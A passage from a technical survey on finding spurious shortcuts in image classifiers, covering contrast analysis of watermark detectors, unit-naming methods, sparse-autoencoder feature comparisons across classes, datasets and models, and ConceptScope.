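Testing the method requires pairs known to share a shortcut. Bykov and colleagues found them by testing the class outputs with inserted Chinese characters, much as *Mark My Words* had done. They counted an output as a watermark detector if its AUC was above 0.9. GoogLeNet had 21 such outputs, including "carton", "broom" and "apron", and DenseNet-161 had 22. The figure of 285 sensitive outputs in GoogLeNet came from a looser standard that also counts outputs that fall when a watermark appears.

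The 21 detectors in GoogLeNet form 21 × 20 / 2 = 210 pairs, and the 22 in DenseNet-161 form 231. To compute the functional distance, Bykov and colleagues used ten images per output, each the one that activated it most strongly in a block of 5,000.

In both networks, the known pairs tended to have higher contrast scores than the other pairs, and the difference was statistically significant. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because each of GoogLeNet's detectors appears in 20 of the 210 pairs, so the scores are far from independent.

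The more useful result is how many known pairs a reviewer would find. Bykov and colleagues kept the 2.5% of pairs that were closest in function and ranked them by contrast score. The last column shows the number of known pairs expected in a random selection from all 499,500 pairs.

| Pairs reviewed, highest score first | Known pairs found, GoogLeNet | Known pairs found, DenseNet-161 | Expected by chance |
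|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8 | 0 | 0.4 to 0.5 |
| 5,000 | 38 | 32 | 2.1 to 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 52 | 42 | 4.2 to 4.6 |

A reviewer who checked the top 10,000 pairs (2% of the total) would find 25% of the known pairs in GoogLeNet and 18% in DenseNet-161, about 12 and 9 times as many, respectively, as expected by chance.

Counting pairs somewhat understates the result. Ten detectors can form only 45 pairs, so the 52 pairs found in GoogLeNet must involve at least 11 of its 21 detectors. By the same reasoning, the 42 pairs in DenseNet-161 involve at least 10 of its 22. A reviewer who notices the watermark in one pair can also test every class for it directly, as *Mark My Words* did. The eight pairs in GoogLeNet's first 1,000 might well be enough to reveal it. In DenseNet-161, the reviewer would have to check more than the first 1,000. Bykov and colleagues needed about three hours for 1,000 pairs,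 so 10,000 would take about 30 hours at the same pace.

Most known pairs don't appear in the top 10,000. One likely reason is that the two halves of the test use different pictures. The AUC measures how an output responds to characters the experimenters inserted, while the functional distance depends on ten ordinary photographs per output. An output for "carton" can be very sensitive to watermarks even if most of its ten top images are good pictures of cartons.

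The test also can't establish how many of the 10,000 pairs are false alarms. Bykov and colleagues point out that they know only about the watermarks, and that other pairs on the list may share shortcuts nobody has identified.

### How much does meaning contribute?

The comparison with chance measures the filter and the ranking together, but only the ranking uses meaning. The filter uses only function and passes 2.5% of the 499,500 pairs, or about 12,500. If the percentiles also count each output's zero distance from itself, as the published definition does, about 11,500 pass. The top 10,000 are therefore 80% to 87% of the pairs that pass. A reviewer who picked 10,000 of these pairs at random, ignoring meaning, would find on average at least 42 known pairs in GoogLeNet, compared with 52 in the ranked top 10,000, and at least 34 in DenseNet-161, compared with 42.

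The results allow a rough estimate of how much comparing meaning adds. Among the pairs that pass the filter, the functional percentile varies only between 0 and 0.025, while the semantic percentile can take almost any value, so semantic distance almost entirely determines the ranking. The first 5,000 pairs contain 38 known pairs in GoogLeNet and 32 in DenseNet-161, while the next 5,000 contain 14 and 10. Known pairs are therefore about three times as common in the half with the more distant meanings.

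In GoogLeNet, 0.42 of every 1,000 pairs are known watermark pairs. The filter raises this to at least 4.2, an increase of at least tenfold, and the ranking raises it to 7.6 in the top 5,000, at most another 1.8-fold. In DenseNet-161, the filter increases the density at least sevenfold and the ranking at most another 1.9-fold, so in both networks most of the enrichment comes from function. The natural comparison would be a ranking by functional distance alone, but Bykov and colleagues don't report results for one.

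The known pairs are also not concentrated at the very top of the ranking. The first 1,000 pairs contain eight of them in GoogLeNet and none in DenseNet-161, whereas an even spread over the first 5,000 would put about eight and six there. This is probably because most of the affected classes are man-made objects, such as cartons, brooms, aprons and safes. WordNet puts them all in one large category, so they are only moderately far apart and rank below pairs such as an animal and an object. Dog breeds, by contrast, are close in meaning. ImageNet has over a hundred of them, which form more than 5,000 pairs, many of them likely to be close in function too. Semantic distance seems to be better at filtering out such closely related classes than at picking out the most suspicious pairs.

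The width of the filter also matters. With the 2.5% filter, the first 1,000 pairs in DenseNet-161 included no known watermark pair. When Bykov and colleagues narrowed the filter to 1% and manually reviewed 1,000 pairs from the same network, they found several classes linked by watermarks.

Still, functional distances are hard to interpret without comparing them with meaning. In another experiment, Bykov and colleagues took 78 networks trained on ImageNet and measured how far each one's functional distances were from an ideal in which every pair of outputs is 0.707 apart, meaning that no output responds to another's top images. They found that more accurate networks were closer to this ideal, and conclude that better models have fewer associations between classes. But the measure doesn't distinguish associations due to real likeness, as between huskies and malamutes, from those due to a watermark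 shared by images of brooms and safes, so the result doesn't establish that better networks rely on fewer shortcuts.

### Visual likeness without kinship

When Bykov and colleagues manually reviewed the 1,000 pairs from DenseNet-161, they attributed only about half to unintended cues. In many of the others, the two classes look alike. The outputs for "snow leopard" and "crossword puzzle" both respond to black-and-white patterns, which are characteristic of both classes, so the pair has a high contrast score even though no shortcut is involved. Bykov and colleagues call this the main limitation of their method, since distance in meaning reflects visual likeness only roughly. They propose trying other semantic distances, including some that experts would define with appearance in mind. For now, they rely on a person to look at the top images of each pair.

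Brust and Denzler (2018), in *Not just a matter of semantics*, measured how closely visual and semantic similarity are related. For all pairs of classes in CIFAR-100, they averaged five WordNet-based measures of semantic similarity and, separately, five measures of visual similarity, such as pixel differences and how often a network confuses the classes. The rank correlation between the two averages was 0.23, while knowing only whether two classes are the same gives 0.17. The network's confusions alone correlated better with semantic similarity, at 0.39. The correlation of 0.23 is low partly because the visual measures barely agreed with one another (0.17 on average, compared with 0.89 for the semantic measures).

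The three pairs with the largest mismatch between looks and meaning all combined "forest" with an animal. Photographs of these animals usually have a forest-like background, so the mismatches come from the setting, and they are the kind that a search for shortcuts is meant to find. The contrast score can't distinguish them from mismatches caused by a coat pattern.

Sometimes the mismatch comes from how WordNet classifies a word. Lu (2015), in *Unsupervised Learning on Neural Network Outputs*, had already compared how similar the ImageNet classes are in GoogLeNet's outputs with their positions in WordNet. In the outputs, the classes most similar to "mushroom" were bolete, agaric, stinkhorn, earthstar and hen-of-the-woods, all fungi. The closest in WordNet were cucumber, artichoke, cardoon, broccoli and cauliflower, because WordNet lists this sense of "mushroom" with the vegetables. The contrast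 score of "mushroom" and "agaric" would therefore be misleadingly high. Lu also found classes with similar outputs that look alike but are far apart in WordNet, such as "soccer ball" and "football helmet".

A different taxonomy might place the mushroom better, but it wouldn't solve the larger problem, because even a perfect measure of meaning would put snow leopards far from crossword puzzles. Existing taxonomies can capture similarity of meaning quite well. *A Comparison of WordNet and Roget's Taxonomy for Measuring Semantic Similarity* counted steps in Roget's thesaurus instead of WordNet, and the result correlated at 0.88 with human judgments of similarity, close to the 0.90 that people reached on the same task.

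### Shortcuts that produce no contrast

A contrast score can't be higher than the pair's semantic percentile. Suppose a network recognises two kinds of fish by the angler holding them. If only 2% of class pairs are as close in meaning as these two, their score is at most 0.02, however similar their outputs are. The score can reveal the shortcut only if the same cue also activates the output for an unrelated class. In DenseNet-161, the cue happened to activate the output for a fishing "reel" as well.

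Contrast analysis cannot find a cue that affects only one class. Bykov and colleagues mention a well-known case from PASCAL VOC 2007, an older collection of photographs, in which many horse pictures had a photographer's watermark. If no other class has the watermark, the output for "horse" has no second output to resemble. Before *Mark My Words*, researchers had linked ImageNet's Chinese watermarks only to the class "carton". If "carton" had been the only class affected, contrast analysis would not have found the problem.

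The method also needs many classes. A network with ten classes has only 45 pairs, which a person can review without a score, and a network with two classes has only one pair.

### Naming hidden units

Contrast analysis requires a label for what each unit represents. Class outputs come with labels, but ImageNet has no "watermark" or "child" class, so these cues show up only as an unexplained similarity between the outputs for two other classes. A hidden unit may respond to the cue itself, but it would have to be named before it could be used in the analysis. Several methods name hidden units automatically.

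*Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) introduced INVERT, a method for naming units. It uses labelled images to calculate a unit's AUC as a detector of each concept, then names the unit after the concept with the highest AUC. INVERT can also combine concepts with AND, OR and NOT. For ImageNet, the candidate concepts are the 1,000 classes and 473 broader WordNet categories, so a single-concept name already has a position in the WordNet tree.

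Bykov and colleagues tested INVERT on class outputs, whose correct names are known. INVERT named 73% of them correctly in ResNet18, 82% in GoogLeNet and 87% in DenseNet-161, while an older method, Network Dissection, named about 19% correctly in each. This is presumably an easy test, because training had tuned these units to the same concepts INVERT could choose from. An error rate of 13% to 27% would be a serious problem for contrast analysis, since each wrong name distorts the semantic distance of every pair that includes the misnamed unit.

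The errors may also be worst for the units where they matter most, those that detect spurious cues. Unit 154 in ResNet18, which DORA had flagged, detects Chinese characters. INVERT first named it "African chameleon", the best match available, because ImageNet has no label for watermarks. Bykov and colleagues then added 50 images with Chinese watermarks and 50 with Latin ones, each set with its own label, and INVERT renamed the unit "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99. So INVERT can confirm a cue only after someone suspects it and supplies the pictures. Without them, two watermark detectors could both be named "African chameleon". Their semantic distance would then be zero, and contrast analysis would never flag them.

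A unit may have more than one reasonable name. For unit 88 in the same network, the combination "recreational vehicle", "trailer truck" or "garbage truck" has an AUC of 0.96 but covers only 0.3% of the images. A broader description built from public transport and motor vehicles covers 1.6%, with an AUC of 0.82. The two descriptions would give different semantic distances, and WordNet has no entry for such combinations.

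INVERT has the drawback of needing labelled images. It also takes more computation than CLIP-Dissect, according to *CoSy* (2024), which evaluates such naming methods. CLIP-Dissect uses a CLIP model to match a unit's activations with a list of words, so nobody has to label the images. Its names aren't always right either. *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning* (2025) applied it to a model of infant learning and found neurons whose names didn't fit the images that activated them most. Some neurons may not correspond to any concept that people have a word for.

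### Replacing WordNet with embeddings

An *embedding* represents a word or picture as a series of numbers, so that similar items have similar numbers. SemanticLens places hidden units in the embedding space of a CLIP-type model, which lets it compare function with meaning without a taxonomy. For each class, Dreyer and colleagues list concepts that should matter and concepts that shouldn't. For "ox", the first list includes curved horns and a wide muzzle, and the second includes palm trees and carts. They calculate the cosine similarity between each unit and each listed concept, subtract the unit's similarity to an empty caption, and keep the unit's highest value for each list. They also measure how much each unit contributes to predictions of "ox". A unit that contributes a lot but matches only the second list indicates a possible shortcut.

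This avoids two of the problems above, because it can examine a single class and doesn't need a second output that behaves similarly. Someone has to write the lists, but units that match neither list are also informative, and Dreyer and colleagues recommend inspecting them by hand. In a ResNet50, such units responded to Indian people, palm trees and watermarks, all of which appear with oxen in ImageNet's photographs. The approach works less well when units respond to several concepts at once, which is partly why many units in VGG-16, an older network, matched neither list.

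*WASP* (2024) also uses embeddings, but analyzes the last layer's weights to find concepts that raise a class's output without being part of the class's meaning.

Embeddings have a weakness that WordNet lacks. Brust and Denzler distinguish semantic *similarity*, which depends only on where concepts sit in a taxonomy, from *relatedness*, which covers any link in meaning. Deer and forests are related but not similar. Since Word2Vec learns from neighbouring words and CLIP from captions, both are likely to place deer near forests and fishing reels near salmon. If contrast analysis used such a distance, these pairs would seem close in meaning and score lower, though they are the kind it is meant to find. Brust and Denzler suggest that using relatedness could bring meaning and appearance into better agreement. That may help for other purposes, but contrast analysis finds suspicious pairs by looking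 for disagreement. Dreyer and colleagues partly avoid the problem by having a person decide which concepts are legitimate for a class, regardless of their distance from it in the embedding space.

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, use no semantic distance. They train a relative of the sparse autoencoder in which fixed weights connect features in one layer to features in later layers. For each class, they find a late feature that strongly influences the class's output. They then compare the weight of each earlier feature's connection to that late feature with how often the two are active together on images of the class. They treat a feature as a candidate spurious cue if its weight is high but it is seldom active on those images. In a network trained on ImageNet, the method singled out graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird", and earlier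 research had also identified both.

Chen and colleagues use co-occurrence in place of meaning, assuming that a cue that belongs to the class will be present in most of its pictures. Many spurious cues are also present in most of them, such as the beach in ImageNet's pictures of leatherback sea turtles. They try to reduce this problem by adding pictures from two other collections. But if the turtles in those pictures are also on beaches, and the network relies on sand, the feature for sand will have a high weight and frequent joint activity, so their scheme will classify it as causal.

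## What does comparing a feature's activity across classes and datasets show?

The contrast score detects unexpected similarity between two units. Another approach compares the values of one sparse autoencoder feature across groups of images. If a feature for open water is much more active on images of waterbirds than on images of landbirds, the background predicts the label in that dataset. The groups can be images with and without a known cue, images of different classes, or two datasets. Researchers can also compare two networks on the same images.

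### The difference in mean activation

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, used the simplest rule of this kind. They split the training images into those with a cue and those without it, averaged each feature's value over each group, and kept feature *j* if

$$\text{mean}_{\text{cue}}(f_j) > \text{mean}_{\text{no cue}}(f_j) + \tau$$

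The margin τ determines how many features pass. They then set these features to zero and checked whether the network made fewer mistakes.

The network was the image half of a CLIP model, which has 12 layers, and each autoencoder had 49,152 features. CLIP can classify images without training on the task. It compares the image with a caption for each class, such as "A photo of a waterbird", and picks the best match. The datasets were Waterbirds, where the cue was the background, and CelebA, where the task was to name the person's gender and the cue was blond hair.

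They ablated features in one layer at a time and chose τ for each layer on validation images. In a strict version, they chose the τ that was best for overall and worst-group accuracy together. In a relaxed version, they let accuracy in the other groups fall by up to 4% if worst-group accuracy rose. Without ablation, worst-group accuracy was 77.8% on CelebA and 22.4% on Waterbirds. The table shows worst-group accuracy after ablation, using the best of several autoencoders for each layer.

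| Layer | CelebA, strict | CelebA, relaxed | Waterbirds, strict | Waterbirds, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.4% | 81.7% | 22.4% | 22.4% |
| 1 | 78.9% | 80.6% | 22.4% | 30.8% |
| 2 | 79.4% | 82.8% | 24.6% | 24.6% |
| 3 | 78.9% | 83.3% | 24.1% | 34.0% |
| 4 | 80.0% | 80.6% | 23.2% | 27.7% |
| 5 | 78.9% | 80.6% | 22.7% | 36.6% |
| 6 | 80.0% | 81.1% | 22.4% | 33.2% |
| 7 | 81.1% | 84.4% | 22.4% | 28.7% |
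| 8 | 81.1% | 85.6% | 22.4% | 24.9% |
| 9 | 79.4% | 86.7% | 22.7% | 22.7% |
| 10 | 80.0% | 83.9% | 22.4% | 22.4% |
| 11 | 80.6% | 83.3% | 22.4% | 23.8% |

The best layers for removing a cue were later for hair colour than for backgrounds. Joseph and colleagues suggest that a diffuse cue such as a background is easier to remove early, before the network mixes it with other information.

The strict gains are small. The CelebA percentages are consistent with a worst group of 180 images, so the improvement from 77.8% to 81.1% is about six more correct answers. The table also reports the best autoencoder for each layer. The controls make the relaxed results more convincing. Removing random features never raised worst-group accuracy above 78.9% on CelebA or 22.6% on Waterbirds. Removing the network's own neurons by the same rule raised it to 80.6% on CelebA and did not change it on Waterbirds.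 CLIP therefore seems to rely on the selected features to some extent. But even the best Waterbirds result, 36.6%, is worse than guessing between two classes, so most of the problem remained after the ablation.

The rule can also select the wrong features, because the cue and the label are correlated in the training data. In the standard Waterbirds training set, 85% of the images with water show a waterbird (1,057 of 1,241), compared with 1.6% of the images with land (56 of 3,554). Suppose a feature detects webbed feet, with a value of 1 on every waterbird and 0 on every landbird. Its mean is 0.85 on water and 0.016 on land, a difference of 0.84. A perfect water feature has a difference of 1. Nearly any τ that selects the water feature will also select the webbed-feet feature, which the network needs. Comparing waterbirds on water only with waterbirds on land would avoid this, since the webbed-feet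 feature would then have a difference of zero, but the training set has only 56 waterbirds on land to average over.

A better solution is to make pairs of images that differ only in the cue. Writing "tiger" on a photograph of something else can make CLIP classify it as a tiger. Joseph and colleagues added words to ImageNet photographs and compared the altered copies with the originals. They selected the features that passed the rule, plus features with similar decoder patterns. Removing these 495 features, about 1% of the total, raised accuracy on three collections of such attacks from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67% and from 54% to 79%. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell by only 0.7 percentage points.

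A feature can also behave differently on two groups but have the same mean on both. For example, if its values are 1, 1, 1, 1 on one group and 0, 0, 0, 4 on the other, both means are 1. *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders* (Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues, 2025) ranked features by the *Wasserstein distance*, which is the average amount by which the values of one group have to move to match those of the other. In this example, it is (1 + 1 + 1 + 3) / 4 = 1.5.

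Bărbălau and colleagues used the top features to remove gender from CLIP's representation of CelebA portraits, then searched the portraits and measured the gap between the gender mix of the results and that of the whole dataset. The gap fell from 0.114 to 0.035. When they chose features by their weight in a classifier trained to predict gender, it fell only to 0.056. Both ways of choosing features also removed useful information, and the worst group's score fell from 0.75 to 0.63, where guessing gives 0.5. An additional step restored this score but left the gap at 0.079. They didn't test the difference in means, so their results don't establish which of the two rules is better.

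All these rules require labels for the cue in advance, so they can only locate where a network represents a cue that someone already suspects.

### ConceptScope: from features to concepts

ConceptScope, which Choi and Lim introduced in 2025, needs only the class labels. For each class, it sorts the features active on that class's images into three types. *Target* concepts are those needed to recognise the class, such as a turtle's shell. *Context* concepts are everything else in the images, such as a beach or the sea. *Bias* concepts are the context concepts that are unusually prominent in the class.

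The features come from an autoencoder trained on a CLIP model's representations of ImageNet photographs. CLIP divides each photograph into a grid of 16 × 16 patches, and the autoencoder gives 32,768 feature values for each patch. Each feature's values are then averaged over the image. Choi and Lim discard features that do not exceed 0.5 on any image, because these rarely have a clear meaning, and features that average more than 0.1 over the dataset, because these are active on too many images. This leaves 3,103 features, about a tenth of the original number. A language model names each one from the five images on which it is most active, for about $7 in total. The names are for human readers and are not used in the sorting.

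The second filter could remove a shortcut. If a watermark appeared on a large share of all images, its feature might average more than 0.1 and never reach the later steps.

### Necessity and sufficiency

To separate target from context, Choi and Lim take 128 images of a class and the 20 most active concepts. The patches where a concept is active form a mask. They compare CLIP's similarity between the class name and three versions of each image: the original, a version without the masked patches, and a version with only those patches. With *s* for this similarity, they average two ratios over the images:

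$$\text{necessity} = \frac{s(\text{original})}{s(\text{concept removed})}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{s(\text{concept only})}{s(\text{original})}$$

Necessity is above 1 if removing the concept makes the image fit the class name less well. Sufficiency is close to 1 if the concept alone fits the name about as well as the whole image does. The *alignment score* is the average of the two.

For one ImageNet image of the class "freight car", the similarity was 0.25. It fell to 0.20 without the patches for "freight train" and rose to 0.27 with only those patches. Necessity is therefore 1.25, sufficiency is 1.08 and the alignment score is about 1.17. Removing the graffiti on the cars changed the similarity almost not at all, and the graffiti alone matched the class name less well than the full image did. So freight train is a target concept and graffiti is a context concept.

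The cut-off between target and context concepts is the mean alignment score for the class plus α standard deviations. Choi and Lim tested how cleanly different values of α divide the scores into two clusters. Across six datasets, α = 0 worked best on average, though α = 1 was slightly better for ImageNet. Target concepts had an average score of 1.01 and context concepts 0.87.

The masks are coarse, so a mask for sand may also remove part of a turtle's flipper, making the sand look more necessary than it is. On a dataset with hand-drawn outlines of 150 kinds of objects and surfaces, the masks scored 0.40 out of 1, compared with 0.30 and 0.10 for two captioning models.

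### The leatherback sea turtle

The final step uses a concept's *strength*, its average value over all images of the class. A context concept counts as a bias if its strength is at least one standard deviation above the mean strength of the class's context concepts.

In ImageNet's images of leatherback sea turtles, the shell and head are target concepts because removing either makes the images fit the class name less well. The sand and sea are context because the turtle remains recognisable without them.

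A made-up example shows how the rule works. Suppose the beach and underwater features each have a value of 0.6 on images of their own setting and 0 elsewhere. If 75% of the turtles are on a beach and 15% are under water, the strengths are 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45 and 0.15 × 0.6 = 0.09. If the class has 13 other context concepts with a strength of 0.03 each, the mean of all 15 is 0.062 and the standard deviation is about 0.105. The cut-off is their sum, 0.167. Only the beach is above it and counts as a bias.

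If instead 45% of the turtles are on a beach and 45% are under water, both strengths are 0.27, the cut-off is about 0.144, and both settings count as biases. The more balanced class has more bias concepts, so the number of bias concepts doesn't measure how one-sided the data are. Even a class with no dominant setting may have a bias concept. If one context concept has a strength of 0.03 and 14 others have 0.02, the first is above the cut-off of about 0.023.

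The rule also compares concepts only within a class. Sand helps a classifier recognise turtles only if it is more common in pictures of turtles than in pictures of other classes. The rule could flag sky in every class even if sky appears equally often in all of them and so contains no information about the label. Comparing a flagged concept's strength across classes would catch such cases.

### How well does ConceptScope find known biases?

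Choi and Lim first tested whether the features detect what they seem to represent. On six datasets with labels for objects, textures, backgrounds, facial attributes, emotions and actions, they picked the best feature for each label and used its value to predict whether the label applied. The features' average F1 score, which combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of true cases found, was 0.72. A language model judging from captions written by two other models scored 0.58 and 0.43. The features scored 0.78 on backgrounds in Waterbirds but only 0.55 on emotions. The comparison favours the features, because Choi and Lim used labelled training images to choose each feature and its cut-off but gave the caption method no such help.

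A second test used datasets with known biases, namely Waterbirds, CelebA and a version of NICO++, a collection of photographs in varied settings. This version pairs each of six broad classes with one background (mammals with rocks, for example) in 75%, 90% or 95% of the training images, while the test images cover all six backgrounds equally. ConceptScope finds each class's bias concepts in the training data. It then retrieves, from another class, the ten test images on which such a concept is most active. *Precision at 10* is the share of these images that have the background or attribute in question.

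The three earlier methods in the table instead train a classifier and look for groups of test images on which it fails. DOMINO groups the images by prediction, label and appearance. FACTS first trains the classifier to rely even more on the bias, and ViG-Bias adds heatmaps.

| Dataset | ConceptScope | ViG-Bias | FACTS | DOMINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| CelebA | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87% |
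| NICO++, 75% tie | 72.9% | 60.0% | 55.0% | 24.0% |
| NICO++, 90% tie | 73.1% | 66.7% | 60.8% | 24.0% |
| NICO++, 95% tie | 74.0% | 65.0% | 61.0% | 24.0% |

Only NICO++ separates the best methods, and ConceptScope leads there by 6 to 13 percentage points. Choosing images at random would give a precision at 10 of about 17%. ConceptScope does this without training a classifier, whereas the other methods can find only biases that cause errors in the test images. However, precision at 10 only measures whether a method can pick out images with the known bias, so it doesn't show how many of the other concepts the method flags are harmless.

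That number matters when nobody knows the biases in advance. On ImageNet, SUN397 (photographs of scenes) and Food101 (photographs of dishes), the method flagged an average of 2.45 bias concepts per class. At that rate, a person would have around 2,450 to review for the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Choi and Lim report necklaces on mannequins, an East Asian cultural setting for "bridegroom", New York City for ice skating rinks, gymnastics competitions for balance beams, and French fries next to burgers. A classifier that relies on East Asian clothing to recognise a bridegroom will probably fail on other weddings, but a preference for burgers with fries may do little harm.

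### Do classifiers use the flagged concepts?

So far, CLIP is the only network used, both to supply the features and to determine which concepts belong to a class. To relate the concepts to other classifiers, Choi and Lim divided each class's test images into four groups by whether the target and bias concepts were stronger or weaker than their average in the training images. They measured the accuracy of 34 networks trained on ImageNet, from older designs such as VGG to recent transformers.

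For all of them, accuracy tended to be highest when both kinds of concepts were strong, lower when only the target was strong, lower still when only the bias was strong, and lowest when both were weak. The pattern also held for ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of the same classes. Networks that were more accurate on the typical images also tended to be more accurate on the unusual ones.

The two groups with strong target concepts are the most relevant to shortcuts, because a network that ignored the bias should do about equally well on both. The lower accuracy without the bias is expected if the networks use it. But the images may also differ in other ways. For example, a turtle under water may be smaller or blurrier than one on a beach, and so harder to recognise even for a network that ignores sand. The results also combine many classes and concepts, so they don't show that any particular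 network relies on any particular concept.

Using CLIP to evaluate concepts causes a further problem because CLIP has its own biases. Choi and Lim pasted 100 albatrosses onto pictures of the ocean and of forests. CLIP's similarity between the pictures and the word "albatross" was 0.281 with the ocean and 0.252 with the forest, so the background affected it. But the alignment scores still separated the bird from its surroundings. The seabird concept scored 1.05 and 1.15 on the two backgrounds, while the ocean and forest concepts scored between 0.83 and 0.88. Three CLIP models trained on different data also mostly agreed on which concepts were targets (0.875 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

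This is good evidence for backgrounds, but it may not apply to every cue. CLIP responds strongly to written words, as the "tiger" example shows. If many photographs of a class contained the class name in print, the lettering alone might match that name well, and ConceptScope could classify it as a target concept. The three CLIP models probably share this weakness, so checking whether they agree wouldn't reveal it.

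*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) describes a method that breaks a classifier's internal activity into concepts and uses gradients, which measure how sensitive the network is to small changes, to pick out those that may be spurious. It needs a set of images the classifier hasn't seen, but no labels for the spurious cue. It audits a model, whereas ConceptScope audits a dataset. Auditing the dataset can flag a bias before anyone trains a classifier, but a particular classifier may not use the flagged cue, or may use one that CLIP's features don't cover.

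### Comparing two datasets

In ImageNet, a beach can look like a normal part of a turtle photograph. A second set of photographs, taken by divers, would show that turtles can appear without beaches and that a classifier relying on sand might fail on those photographs.

Flora, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *LatentDiff*, automate this comparison. They run both datasets through the same CLIP model and sparse autoencoder, then compare the distribution of each feature's values in dataset A with its distribution in dataset B. Their measure is the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*. If *P* and *Q* are the two distributions and *M* is their average, it is

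$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}D(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}D(Q\,\|\,M)$$

where *D* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The result is 0 if the distributions are identical. The difference in means then shows which dataset has more of the feature.

This measure is good at picking out features that are rarely active. Suppose one feature is active on 5% of the images in A and none in B, another is active on 50% in A and 60% in B, and both take the same value whenever they are active. The second has the larger difference in means, but its divergence is about 0.007 bits, compared with 0.025 for the first, so the first ranks higher.

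To test LatentDiff, Flora and colleagues built pairs of datasets that differ in about 5% to 50% of their images. For example, both sets might contain thousands of images of dogs, but only one includes dogs with surfboards and only the other includes dogs with motorcycles. The score was the similarity in meaning between the correct word and the best of the five highest-ranked features. LatentDiff averaged 0.55, compared with 0.30 for VisDiff, an earlier method that writes captions for a random sample of images and has a language model summarise the differences. VisDiff did worse as the distinguishing images became rarer, while LatentDiff did not. LatentDiff took about one hour, compared with more than five for VisDiff.

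In one pair of datasets, the dogs appeared with horses in one and with computers in the other, and the method returned "pasture". The scoring counts this as only partly right, but it is the kind of answer someone looking for shortcuts needs, because a network could use the pasture to recognise the horses.

The method can find a difference only if the autoencoder has a feature for it. To find other differences, Flora and colleagues also trained a small classifier to tell the two datasets apart, took the ten most distinctive images from each, and used other models to describe them. This approach scored 0.47 on its own and 0.68 when combined with the features.

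*Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (2025) applies a similar idea to more than 30 million images from widely used collections. It groups the features into 100 themes and finds, for example, that YFCC, a collection of Flickr photographs, has many urban scenes. Even CC3M and CC12M, two collections of web images built by similar methods, differ in their themes. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares real photographs with pictures that an image generator made from the same captions. A feature that is active on the photographs but not on the generated pictures therefore points to something the generator leaves out.

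### Comparing two models

Researchers can also compare two networks on the same images. If only one has a feature for written text, that network is the obvious one to test for a reliance on text. To make this comparison, researchers have to work out which of the networks' features correspond.

Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one set of 6,144 features for three networks at once: DINOv2, SigLIP (trained on images with captions) and ViT (trained on the ImageNet labels). Each training step picks one network at random and encodes its activity on a set of images as a few active features. Each of the three networks has its own decoder, which learns to rebuild that network's activity on the same images from these features. This pushes each feature towards the same meaning in all three networks.

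They then counted how often each feature was active when the activity came from each network. If *p<sub>i</sub>* is the share of these activations that come from network *i*, the *firing entropy* is

$$FE = -\frac{1}{\log 3}\sum_{i=1}^{3} p_i \log p_i$$

The score is 1 if all three networks activate the feature equally often and 0 if only one network activates it. If two networks activate it equally often and the third never does, the score is log 2 / log 3 ≈ 0.63. More than 1,000 features scored at or near 1, and a second group scored around 0.6, as expected for features shared by two networks. Few scored below 0.2. Some features specific to DINOv2 responded to lines that meet at a vanishing point or to scenes seen at an angle, and some specific to SigLIP responded to text.

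A feature could be active equally often in all three networks but on different patches in each, so Thasarathan and colleagues also measured how often it was active in all three on the same patch. Only 27% of activations in DINOv2, 34% in SigLIP and 33% in ViT occurred on patches where the feature was active in all three networks.

The researchers also generated images to activate the same feature in each network. For a feature that seemed to represent brown grass, some networks' images contained birds. These networks apparently mix the animal with its surroundings, which someone looking only at photographs of grass could miss. The researchers didn't test for shortcuts, but a difference like this would be a good place to start looking for them.

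Other methods match features after training. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) takes a CLIP feature for Brazil and searches DINOv2's features for a counterpart. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) compares two networks concept by concept to find what one of them is missing. *Representational Difference Explanations* (2025) isolates the differences between two networks without training an autoencoder, and its results can also point to differences in the training data. For language models, *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) sorts features into those found only before further training, only after it, or both, and *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends the approach to models with different designs. A hospital that adapts a general image network to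 X-rays could use the before-and-after comparison to separate cues the network already had from those it learned from the hospital's images.

A network may have a concept even if its autoencoder has no matching feature, because the autoencoder may have divided the activity differently. When Thasarathan and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder on each network, only 23% to 38% of the shared features had a close counterpart in that autoencoder. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) examines the same problem for autoencoders trained on a single network from different random starting points. ConceptScope's results on known biases seem less sensitive to this problem, since they varied little across four separately trained autoencoders.

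A feature that all the networks share may still be harmful. If they all learned from photographs in which turtles lie on beaches, they may all associate sand with turtles, and comparing the networks won't reveal a difference.

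## Can a model's weights reveal a shortcut when no counterexample exists?

Suppose that every leatherback turtle in the training and test images lies on sand, and that no other class has sand in its pictures. A classifier that recognises turtles by the sand would make no mistakes, so searching its errors would not reveal the shortcut. The images that could expose it are *counterexamples*, which contain either the cue (sand) or the labelled object (a turtle) but not both, such as an empty beach or a turtle under water.

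Even methods that don't need labels for the cue often need counterexamples. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, found that a fully trained network handles most images with a shared rule but fits the counterexamples individually, so a fixed change to the input flips its answers on them far more often. Rebalancing the training data with the images found this way raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the true groups were known. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a test for text classifiers that counts how often the model predicts a label on examples that contain the cue but have a different label. Neither method works if the data contain no counterexamples.

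A network's weights determine how it would classify an empty beach, even if no one has a picture of one. The weights are easiest to interpret in the last layer, where each class output is a weighted sum of the previous layer's features. But a typical last layer has millions of weights, and the features are unlabeled.

### Sparse final layers

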